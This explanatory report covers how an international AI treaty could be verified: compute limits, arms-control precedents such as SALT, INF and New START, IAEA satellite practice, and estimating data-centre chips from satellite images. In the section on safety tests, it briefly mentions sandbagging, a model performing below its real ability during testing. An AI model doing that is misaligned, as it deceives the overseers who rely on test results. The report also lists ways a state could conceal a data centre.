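# Remote sensing and other technical means of verifying an AI treaty, and the states that lack them

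## What an AI treaty would have to verify

A treaty on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, or at least to let others monitor it. Each party would want evidence of whether the others were complying. This could come from satellite images, governments' reports on their own facilities, instruments inside buildings or visiting inspectors. Arms control treaties have used all of these for decades. Only a few states have the satellites and intelligence services to gather much of this evidence themselves. The rest would have to rely on evidence from others or do without it.

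Monitoring is collecting evidence about whether a state is keeping an agreement, and verification is judging from that evidence whether it is. An analyst monitors a building by photographing it from orbit every week, and a government makes a verification judgement when it concludes from the photographs that the building breaks the treaty. Enforcement is what states then do about a breach, from diplomatic protest to sanctions or active disruption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest draft of an AI treaty so far, keeps enforcement separate because methods for catching a secret violation do nothing to stop a state that breaks the rules openly.

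States that would all gain from restraint may still refuse it if none can tell whether the others are cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each protect themselves and both end up worse off. Its historical example is the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles made more deals possible between Washington and Moscow and helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

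No treaty that caps or monitors advanced AI exists as of December 2026. In July, twenty-nine countries signed a treaty to set up an intergovernmental AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, but the official wording in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains no promise of limits or verification. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since announced the launch of the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Pressure for a stronger agreement has grown. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments towards a slowdown in September, which outside experts assess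 in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Public calls for limits on AI's abilities and for lasting human control followed in the autumn, and 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast in an October poll quoted by josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* But there are reasons to doubt that a treaty is near. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with only an agreement to hold more talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

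### Why most proposals limit computing power

Developers make an AI model by running a large body of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The whole process is called a training run. The arithmetic takes place on AI chips, which are processors designed for this work. Their computing power is usually measured against Nvidia's H100, and an "H100-equivalent" is any amount of hardware with the computing power of one H100. A data centre is a building that houses such chips, often many thousands of them, with their power supply and cooling. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes, measured in FLOP. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

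An AI developer needs computing power, data and algorithms. The data and algorithms fit on a portable drive. Harack and colleagues think chips are the easiest of the three inputs to control in a way that others can check, because they are physical objects. Scher and colleagues add that the chips are expensive, that frontier work takes thousands of them, and that few companies can make them.

Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility. These limits are severe. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly four times the maximum training compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill on American developers, uses the term "frontier model"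 only for systems above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's ceiling.

A rough calculation shows how the chip limit relates to the training limits. An H100 running at half its peak speed, on the low-precision arithmetic suited to AI, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. A cheat with one small hidden cluster could therefore carry out runs that require approval without getting it, but would struggle to carry out a prohibited one.

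Any such limit weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in little more than four years a run of 10²² FLOP, the bottom of the monitored range, would match what a run at the 10²⁴ ceiling produces today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer architecture behind today's language models brought a sevenfold saving. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computation. This is much more to ask of states and much harder to check, since the verifier has to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence about the work of some thousands of specialists. The alternative is to keep lowering the thresholds, but each reduction adds smaller and more numerous sites to those that must be monitored.

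### Four kinds of rule and the traces they leave

Negotiators have to turn a political aim such as "slow down" into checkable claims before anyone can verify it. Much of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is about this step. The rule negotiators choose largely determines which evidence will be useful.

If a treaty limits the size of training runs, the best clue from outside a data centre is its electricity use. Wasil and colleagues think that a reasonably accurate figure for the energy supplied to a data centre would give an approximate count of the operations performed there, though perhaps only well enough to expose large violations. But data centres also use power for inference, which means running finished models for customers, and a limit on training does not cover that. To tell training from inference, the verifier needs digital traces such as activity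 logs from the chips, and Wasil and colleagues suspect that even on-site inspectors would need them. The treaty must also define what counts as part of a training run. The US bill adds any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run; without such a clause, a developer could split one forbidden run into several lawful ones.

A limit on the number, size or location of data centres would be easier to verify, because large data centres are hard to build secretly. Their construction, cooling equipment and waste heat can be detected to some degree from above. Chips that cross borders appear in customs records, and banks may hold evidence of the payments. Wasil and colleagues also list ways to avoid detection: a builder can put the site underground, release its heat into a lake or the sea, place it inside a power station where its electricity use would not stand out, or buy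 through shell companies.

Under some agreements, a state might only have to notify the others before it begins a large run. The notice is then the first piece of evidence. If it gives the place, the dates, the number of chips and the planned total compute, a verifier can compare each of these with power readings, logs and accounts from staff. Failing to give notice is the serious breach, because an unannounced run leaves the same traces as any other but the verifier doesn't know where to look for them.

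Required safety tests leave almost nothing for an outside observer to find, and satellites cannot help verify them. The evidence consists of test records, results and the model itself, all of it digital and most of it commercially or militarily sensitive. A verifier would have to establish that the developer tested the same model it later deployed, and that the model did not perform below its real ability during testing, a problem known as sandbagging. This is difficult even when the developer and verifier are not in hostile states. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

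### Checking what states declare and finding what they do not

Any verification regime must check that the sites a state has declared comply with the rules, and find sites that it has not declared. Wasil and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and the methods for each differ.

At a declared site, the verifier has an address and, usually, some right of access. Inspectors can count chips, attach instruments and question employees. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding a run from them to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison seems fair for declared sites, but an undeclared site has no inspectors, and verifiers may have to search a whole country to find it.

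A state can conduct that search with its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence systems, which arms controllers call national technical means and which need no permission from the country under suspicion. Scher and colleagues would add supply-chain records, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. They insist on tracing chips sold before the treaty as well as new ones, because they argue that the danger depends on the number of chips that escape monitoring, not their share of the world's stock. Accounting for known chips also helps the search for hidden ones. If sales records put 100,000 chips in a country and inspectors can account for only 90,000, the searchers know they are looking for 10,000.

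According to Harack and colleagues, unilateral methods can show only the broad outline of what another state is doing, such as its investment in chips and power, but not which computations its machines perform. Checking those computations requires that state's cooperation, and much of the necessary equipment does not yet exist in usable form. They conclude that rules on data-centre computation are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort.

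This seems to contradict AI Frontiers, whose title describes a slowdown as ready now, but much depends on how much computing the treaty would still allow. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres reopen. It is far easier to verify that a data centre is idle than that a busy one is running only lawful computations. So a crude treaty may be verifiable already, but at an economic cost that few governments would accept.

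### Missed violations, false alarms and time

Every verification method misses some violations and raises some false alarms about compliant sites. The false alarms add up quickly when most of the monitored sites are compliant.

Suppose a verifier watches 1,000 large buildings, ten of which hide forbidden data centres, with a method that flags 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. It would flag nine of the ten violators and about 50 of the 990 innocent buildings, so about five in six accusations would be wrong. If the verifier requires a second, independent sign with the same error rates before accusing anyone, false alarms fall to two or three, but it catches eight violators instead of nine. If it accepts either sign as sufficient, it catches almost every violator, but false alarms rise to nearly 100.

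Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. The example supports them, but someone still has to decide whether false alarms or missed violations matter more. States will disagree about this, because those that fear a rival's secret project will want to tolerate false alarms and those that expect to be falsely accused will not.

Verification must also detect violations in time. For Wasil and colleagues, that means before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and with AI the interval could be very short. On the assumptions used above, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Satellite images may give months of warning while the data centre is being built, but once it is running, a state that expels the inspectors could pass that threshold before the treaty's council next meets. Scher and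 colleagues acknowledge this risk. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to let existing AI services continue and to rely on strong verification and a readiness to enforce.

### Inspecting civilian activity and watching a rival

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two traditions within nuclear verification, which writers on AI often treat as one thing when they borrow from it.

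The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works inside states to check that civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. It aims to detect in good time any diversion of enough nuclear material for a weapon. A state that refuses the agency's safeguards is already in breach, whether or not it has diverted any material. The nearest AI equivalent would be an inspectorate that keeps account of chips and how their owners use them.

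Arms control takes place between rivals. Each party tries to determine whether the other is keeping to the agreed restrictions, under a verification protocol they negotiate. Panda and McKeon stress that verification has no general form. The INF Treaty allowed extremely intrusive checks, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies on a remote network of monitoring stations.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines international inspection with the arms control model, in which each party relies on its own intelligence. It would monitor large clusters of chips in every member state, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear material, but would make special provision for the United States and China, as founding members of the agreement's governing council, to verify compliance independently. This makes sense for those two powers, since neither is likely to trust its security to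 an inspectorate's findings. Other states would fare very differently under the two approaches. An international inspectorate can give every member the same findings, whereas under the arms control model a state without satellites or agents of its own depends on what friendly states choose to share.

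## National technical means in earlier arms treaties

The arms control model depends on national technical means, a term that first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, Krepon (2010) calls it a polite way of saying "spy satellites", but it has always also covered seismometers, radio antennas that pick up signals from missile tests, and aircraft that sample the air for radioactive particles. No treaty lists the systems. According to *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), negotiators left the term undefined to protect sources and methods and to keep each side a little unsure of what the other could see.

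These means are national because the state that owns them collects the evidence, interprets it and decides whether anyone else sees it. With cooperative means, the watched state makes itself easier to observe, for example by opening the door of a missile silo when a satellite is due overhead. International means belong to a treaty body. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions, and its members share the data. Public means are commercial satellite images and other open sources. In 2021 several teams of private analysts used such images to reveal, within two months, that China was building hundreds of missile silos in its north. Morić and Korda think US intelligence already knew about many of the silos, but the private analysts could publish their pictures.

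### Three inspections or seven

The first long argument over what national means could prove was about nuclear tests. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion produces a seismic signal, but with the instruments of the time seismologists could not always tell a small test from a small earthquake. American scientists also calculated that a cheating state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have to drill for debris at the site.

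The United States first wanted as many as twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory but had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspectors as spies and would accept only two or three inspections. He also believed that an American negotiator had hinted that about three would be enough, which President Kennedy denied. Neither side moved any further. That August they settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could rely on its own instruments to detect them. The treaty still allowed underground tests and so did little to slow the growth of the arsenals, as Woolf (2026) observes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*.

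A calculation with invented figures shows the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose that seismologists record twenty events in a year that they cannot identify, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose their sites at random. Three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. If five of the twenty events were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. Seven is clearly better, but only inspecting all twenty sites would remove the doubt. The calculation cannot establish whether a 60% risk of exposure would deter a government, or whether a few undetected small tests would do more harm than having no ban. Those were political judgements, and Kennedy also had to find a number that the Senate would accept. Half a century later, American and Russian negotiators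 settled on eighteen inspections a year for New START. Morić and Korda regard that figure too as a choice that different politics could change.

### The two clauses of 1972

By the early 1970s both superpowers could photograph each other's missile bases from orbit, but either could have jammed, dazzled or destroyed the other's satellites, or hidden its weapons from them. In Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The article also required each party to use these means in keeping with international law, so both governments formally accepted observation from space as a legitimate way to check a treaty.

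The ban on interference protected satellites while they were verifying the treaty, but it did not prohibit anti-satellite weapons. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a factory that had always built missiles under a roof could continue to do so. A new cover over a launch site, however, might be a breach regardless of what lay beneath it. Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission in which the parties could raise ambiguous activities and cases of unintended interference. This allowed governments to discuss a puzzling satellite photograph privately before making a public accusation.

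The same two clauses appear in Article V of the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas with no more than 100 launchers in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. Around the capital, the radars had to stand inside circles no more than three kilometres across. The Interim Agreement limited launchers for long-range missiles because analysts could count silos from above but could not count spare missiles in a warehouse or warheads under a nose cone. As a result, the agreements of the 1970s did not limit the number of warheads, and both sides put more of them on each missile.

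### Counting rules and displays

Later negotiators found ways to limit things that satellites could not see directly. One was the counting rule, which assigns every object of a given type a fixed load, whatever it actually carries. SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as carrying them. The United States could watch the flight tests and count the launchers without looking inside each one. Such a rule may overcount a state's weapons, but other states can check compliance from outside. An AI treaty could similarly count each data centre as holding as many chips as its power supply could run.

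The US Senate never voted on SALT II. According to Morić and Korda, both governments still observed it until 1986 and verified compliance without on-site inspections, using satellite images and human, signals and electronic intelligence. This is the best historical case for verification by national means alone, but it involved large weapons of known types and two rivals with intelligence services of comparable reach.

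The INF Treaty of 1987 shows the limits of satellite imagery. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and a ban is usually easier to verify than a quota because a single sighting proves a breach. But the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles while it kept the SS-25, a longer-range missile with a similar first stage. One of the treaty's two ways of dealing with this resemblance was to let Washington request a display at an SS-25 base up to six times a year for the first few years. The Soviet side then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles into the open, where they stayed for twelve hours while American satellites passed over.

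The other remedy was to station inspectors on site, since satellites could not see inside a closed truck and still cannot. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They had weight sensors and X-ray scanners.

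The strategic arms treaties of 1991 and 2010, START I and New START, combined all these methods. The parties used displays to prove that weapons were gone. They cut old bombers into pieces and, under New START, left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 warheads. It counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, though bombers carried none in peacetime and could carry many in war. For missiles, it counted the actual number of warheads. The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other of changes, and gave every missile and bomber a unique identifying tag. Satellites could check much of this at bases and airfields. Counting the warheads on a missile required inspectors, who picked the missile, had the host show them its front section with a cover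 over the warheads, and counted the bumps in the cover.

### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The two sides had made eighteen visits a year before that, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the United States withheld its own data in response, so the treaty's limits had almost no agreed verification for its last three years.

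This was an unplanned test of national technical means. In January 2025 the US State Department still assessed with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda conclude that remote monitoring could reveal significant violations for at least two years without inspectors or cooperation. That seems right for silos and submarines, which take years to build. The case is weaker for warheads, which a crew can add to an existing missile out of sight. American analysts could also draw on more than a decade of declarations and visits, but that knowledge becomes less useful every year.

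New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, but Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Donald Trump wants a new and better treaty instead. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

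The treaty's promise not to interfere with the other side's technical means ended with it, as CSIS's *A New Era* notes. Krepon had warned in 2010 that this protection rested on very few treaties, and the INF Treaty has since collapsed as well. The promise between Washington and Moscow now survives, if at all, in older agreements such as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which renews every five years unless one side ends it. Even so, neither side will necessarily attack the other's satellites, because each still needs its own and the other could retaliate in kind.

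Commercial satellites may be more exposed. In October 2026, US officials accused Russia of threatening a Finnish-operated satellite that supplies images to Ukraine and other countries (Eckel, *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*). A clause like the 1972 one protects the other party's national technical means, and it is doubtful that it would cover a private satellite from a third country. If an AI treaty relied on commercial images, its drafters would have to name those satellites in the clause.

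### A plan for nuclear limits without inspectors

Three months before New START expired, Morić, of Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a replacement that would rely almost entirely on satellites for verification. They think Russia will not readmit inspectors soon and that a weaker agreement is better than none. The new agreement could be a treaty or an informal arrangement, which would not need ratification.

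Their plan has two steps. Washington and Moscow would first reaffirm New START's limits, resume their exchanges of data and notifications, and promise again not to interfere with each other's technical means. They would then add what the proposal calls cooperative technical means:

- The inspecting side would choose a silo or a docked submarine and name a time window, and the host would open the doors or hatches for the satellites.
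- Bombers and mobile launchers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space.
- The host would take the cover off a chosen missile and expose its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, so that analysts could count them. Alternatively, a counting rule would assign each type of missile a fixed number.

The proposal does not specify how many satellites are needed, but it requires the time between passes to be shorter than the time a state would need to cheat. An American study from 2000 estimated that loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about twelve hours, so a satellite has to pass more often than that. Optical satellites cannot image a site through cloud or in the dark, but radar satellites can, because they send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes. Morić's earlier simulations suggest that either type of commercial satellite alone already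 passes often enough, and produces clear enough images, to detect a loading operation.

The resolution a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to establish. Images with pixels of 2.5 to 4.5 metres can show the vehicles that load a silo, and pixels of 1.2 to 2.5 metres can show that its door is open. Establishing whether there is a missile inside is much harder. The sharpest widely sold images have pixels of about 30 centimetres. In one such image of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites can resolve 10 centimetres or better, which outsiders learned in 2019 when Trump posted one of their images online. A verifier with images that sharp, good weather and the host's help could probably tell a full silo from an empty one, unless the host had put a decoy inside.

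Morić and Korda admit other gaps. Images cannot distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy, so counting re-entry vehicles gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Satellites do not yet watch any place continuously, so a few warheads could leave a storage site unseen. To make this harder, the host might lay metal chains across the access roads. Passing trucks would shift the chains, and a radar satellite could detect the change on its next pass. The plan for storage sites would still need some inspectors at the start to confirm that places declared empty were empty. At first, the regime would be less likely to catch a violation than one with regular visits. Morić and Korda expect the difference to shrink as analysts learn the normal pattern of activity at each site, and they consider a refusal to cooperate a better warning sign than most things an inspector would find.

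This last argument matters most. Because the host decides what to show, a single display proves little, and the method is valuable because displays accumulate and refusing one is awkward. The method also requires an object that can be displayed. Under an AI treaty, a state could display chips and buildings, but it could not display a training run in the same way.

### How the IAEA uses commercial images

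The IAEA owns no satellites and buys its images from companies. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and has inspectors at most of them only some of the time. Its analysts compare images with what a state has declared, so inspectors can ask about an undeclared new building on their next visit. They also use radar to cover the periods between photographs. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which depends very precisely on the distance to the ground. If the phase pattern of a yard is the same on two passes, almost nothing there has moved, while a change means that something has disturbed the surface, even if photographs show no difference.

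Satellite images matter most where inspectors cannot go. North Korea expelled the IAEA's staff in 2009, and the agency has since monitored the Yongbyon nuclear complex largely from space. Steam, cooling water discharges and vehicle movements suggest that a reactor or a plant is running. But without access the agency cannot confirm what the equipment inside is doing, as its reports on the country acknowledge.

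Commercial images also gave the agency evidence that was easier to defend to its own members, because a doubtful government can order another image of the same place. In 1993, when the agency suspected North Korea of hiding nuclear waste, American spy-satellite pictures helped persuade its governing board. The board largely had to trust the United States, and North Korea dismissed the pictures as an American fabrication.

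### Where the clauses occur

In April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database of arms control agreements kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to look for lessons for AI. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did. They report that the database's ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven bans on concealment are all in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty that protected national technical means would therefore, in their view, be new.

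The treaty texts do not support this. Krepon lists two multilateral agreements with the non-interference clause, the CTBT of 1996 and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990. Article IV of the CTBT, which came out of long disputes over whose intelligence should count, forbids every party to interfere with national technical means that operate lawfully. Article XV of the CFE Treaty does the same and also bans concealment, with an exception for normal training and maintenance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* confirms that the treaty's inspections were meant to work alongside national means used under that article. The count could be correct for the database, which may leave these treaties out or classify their clauses differently, but it is wrong as a general statement about arms control.

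Drafters of an AI treaty with many members could copy wording from the CTBT or the CFE Treaty. The CFE text is more useful because it also protects "multinational" technical means. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) discusses these in part of a chapter. Under such a clause, several states without satellites of their own could share one and claim the same protection for it as a superpower claims for its own. But both precedents are little tested in practice. The CTBT has never entered into force, and Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

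A second team, Wan, Miars and colleagues, used the database in *Trust but Quantify* to score how demanding verification is in 31 agreements, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score combines six features: the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, whether the treaty provides for national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks cover. The first two count most. START I scores highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but because of the exceptions, Wan and colleagues think political conditions matter more than danger. The top three treaties were all between Washington and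 Moscow, which each had the motive and the means to demand a great deal of the other.

These figures describe the treaties' text, and the ranking depends on weights that the team chose and lets users change. New START would have scored just as well in 2024, when no inspections were taking place. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17.35, although its main parties may send observers to any station at any time. The index also gives little weight to national technical means, which were nearly all the verification SALT II had and nearly all that was left of New START's at the end.

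## What satellites can and cannot show about a data centre

Satellites could count missile silos, submarines and bombers because few other things look like them. A data centre is a large, flat-roofed building much like a warehouse, and the chips a treaty would limit are inside it. But those chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that brings in the power and removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Most of what satellites can establish about a data centre comes from that equipment.

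### Light, heat and radar

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, and what an analyst can recognise in their images depends on the resolution. At 10 metres, the resolution of Europe's free Sentinel-2 images, a hall 200 metres long and 100 metres wide fills 200 pixels. That is enough to see that a builder has cleared the land, put up a building and finished the roof. At 0.5 metres, the same hall fills 80,000 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives this as the resolution at which analysts can identify substations, generators and cooling towers. To identify the small fans on some cooling units, they need 0.3 metres or finer.

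Thermal satellites record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, so they also work at night, though not through cloud. Their images are coarser than visible-light images because infrared wavelengths are longer. The finest detail a telescope can resolve is about 1.22 times the wavelength, multiplied by the distance and divided by the width of the mirror. For a half-metre mirror 500 kilometres up, that is 0.6 metres in green light but about 5 metres at an infrared wavelength of four micrometres. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, unusually sharp for a thermal satellite. A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide covers only one or two of its pixels, so an analyst could not count such fans reliably but might well see which rows of cooling units or which transformers were warm.

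SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* describes such heat patterns as proof that a site has gone from construction to operation, often available days or weeks before the owner announces the change. SatVu sells these images, and its public evidence is thin. In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed activity there in near-real time. But the satellite had most likely taken the picture in 2023, before it failed in orbit, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu hopes eventually to have enough satellites for up to 20 passes a day, DataCentreNews UK reports.

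Even frequent thermal images would be a poor way to measure a data centre's power use, because they record surface temperature rather than how much heat leaves the building. A roof of 10,000 square metres that is ten degrees warmer than its surroundings radiates only about 0.6 megawatts (MW) more than an equal area of those surroundings, while the chips beneath it might use 80 MW. Nearly all of that power leaves as warm air or water vapour, and wind and humidity affect how warm the cooling equipment looks from above. A thermal image is therefore much better evidence that a site is running than of how much power it uses.

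Radar satellites can see through cloud, so they could follow construction in places where optical satellites rarely get a clear view. They may also detect movement. ICEYE, which operates radar satellites, found that the turning rotors of parked Mi-26 helicopters leave a recognisable mark in its images. Those rotors are 32 metres across, though, and a cooling fan might not show up. The Federation of American Scientists leaves the use of radar on data centres to future research.

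### From fans to chips

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how staff use images to estimate the chips inside.

Analysts first have to know where to look, and they usually learn this from company announcements, news reports, permits or their own earlier research. Analysts who had read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already identified an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

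The next task is to identify the parts of the site. The main halls are the largest buildings and often have pale roofs. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Three kinds of equipment together mark out an AI data centre:

- A substation usually looks like a grey slab with transformers, metal frames and cables on it. In China and the Gulf states it may be inside a building.
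- Backup generators are long, narrow boxes in regular rows beside a hall, without fans.
- Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.

Analysts then count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans' diameter, and must correctly identify the type of unit. A cooling tower gives off heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans, while an air-cooled chiller blows air over coils and has many small ones. Each chiller at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, has 24 fans. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

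Epoch estimates cooling capacity from fans using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

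The capacity of the cooling equipment leads to the power of the computing equipment, which Epoch calls IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. To estimate the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. The calculation can't be mechanical. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building an IT power of 79 MW, far less than 210 MW of cooling would suggest. Spare cooling capacity might explain the gap. If so, an estimate based on cooling equipment can greatly overstate the computing inside, even when the equipment is measured perfectly.

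The last step is from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

For many chips, Epoch uses a combined overhead factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power. But satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, so Epoch infers the type from the owner, the opening date and its estimates of which chips that owner was buying then. The chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. Google's three working buildings in Omaha have the same estimated power, but Epoch estimates the capacity of the first, from early 2024, at 40,000 H100-equivalents and that of the third, from mid-2026, at 111,000.

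The power used for a given amount of computing varies just as much between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or 0.85 kilowatts each. An analyst who applied the Memphis ratio to Horinger would estimate 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times too many. A treaty that limited computing power would therefore need evidence of chip types from declarations, sales records or inspectors. Limiting megawatts instead would avoid this problem, but would allow more computation to whichever side had the more efficient chips.

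### Signs that a site is running

Analysts can also look for evidence that the fans are turning. Many satellite cameras do not record all colours at once. Sentinel-2, for example, records its colour bands a fraction of a second apart, according to Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. When software combines the bands into one picture, still objects look normal, but anything that moved appears as separate coloured copies because it was in a different place in each band.

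The distance between the copies is the object's speed multiplied by the delay. *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) shows this in an image of San Diego, where an aeroplane at the airport appears three times in different colours. Boats in the same image moved too slowly for their copies to separate, so they have only a green leading edge and a blue trailing edge. *Velocity Analysis of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images* (2024) describes subtracting one colour band from another, which removes most of the still background and leaves the moving object.

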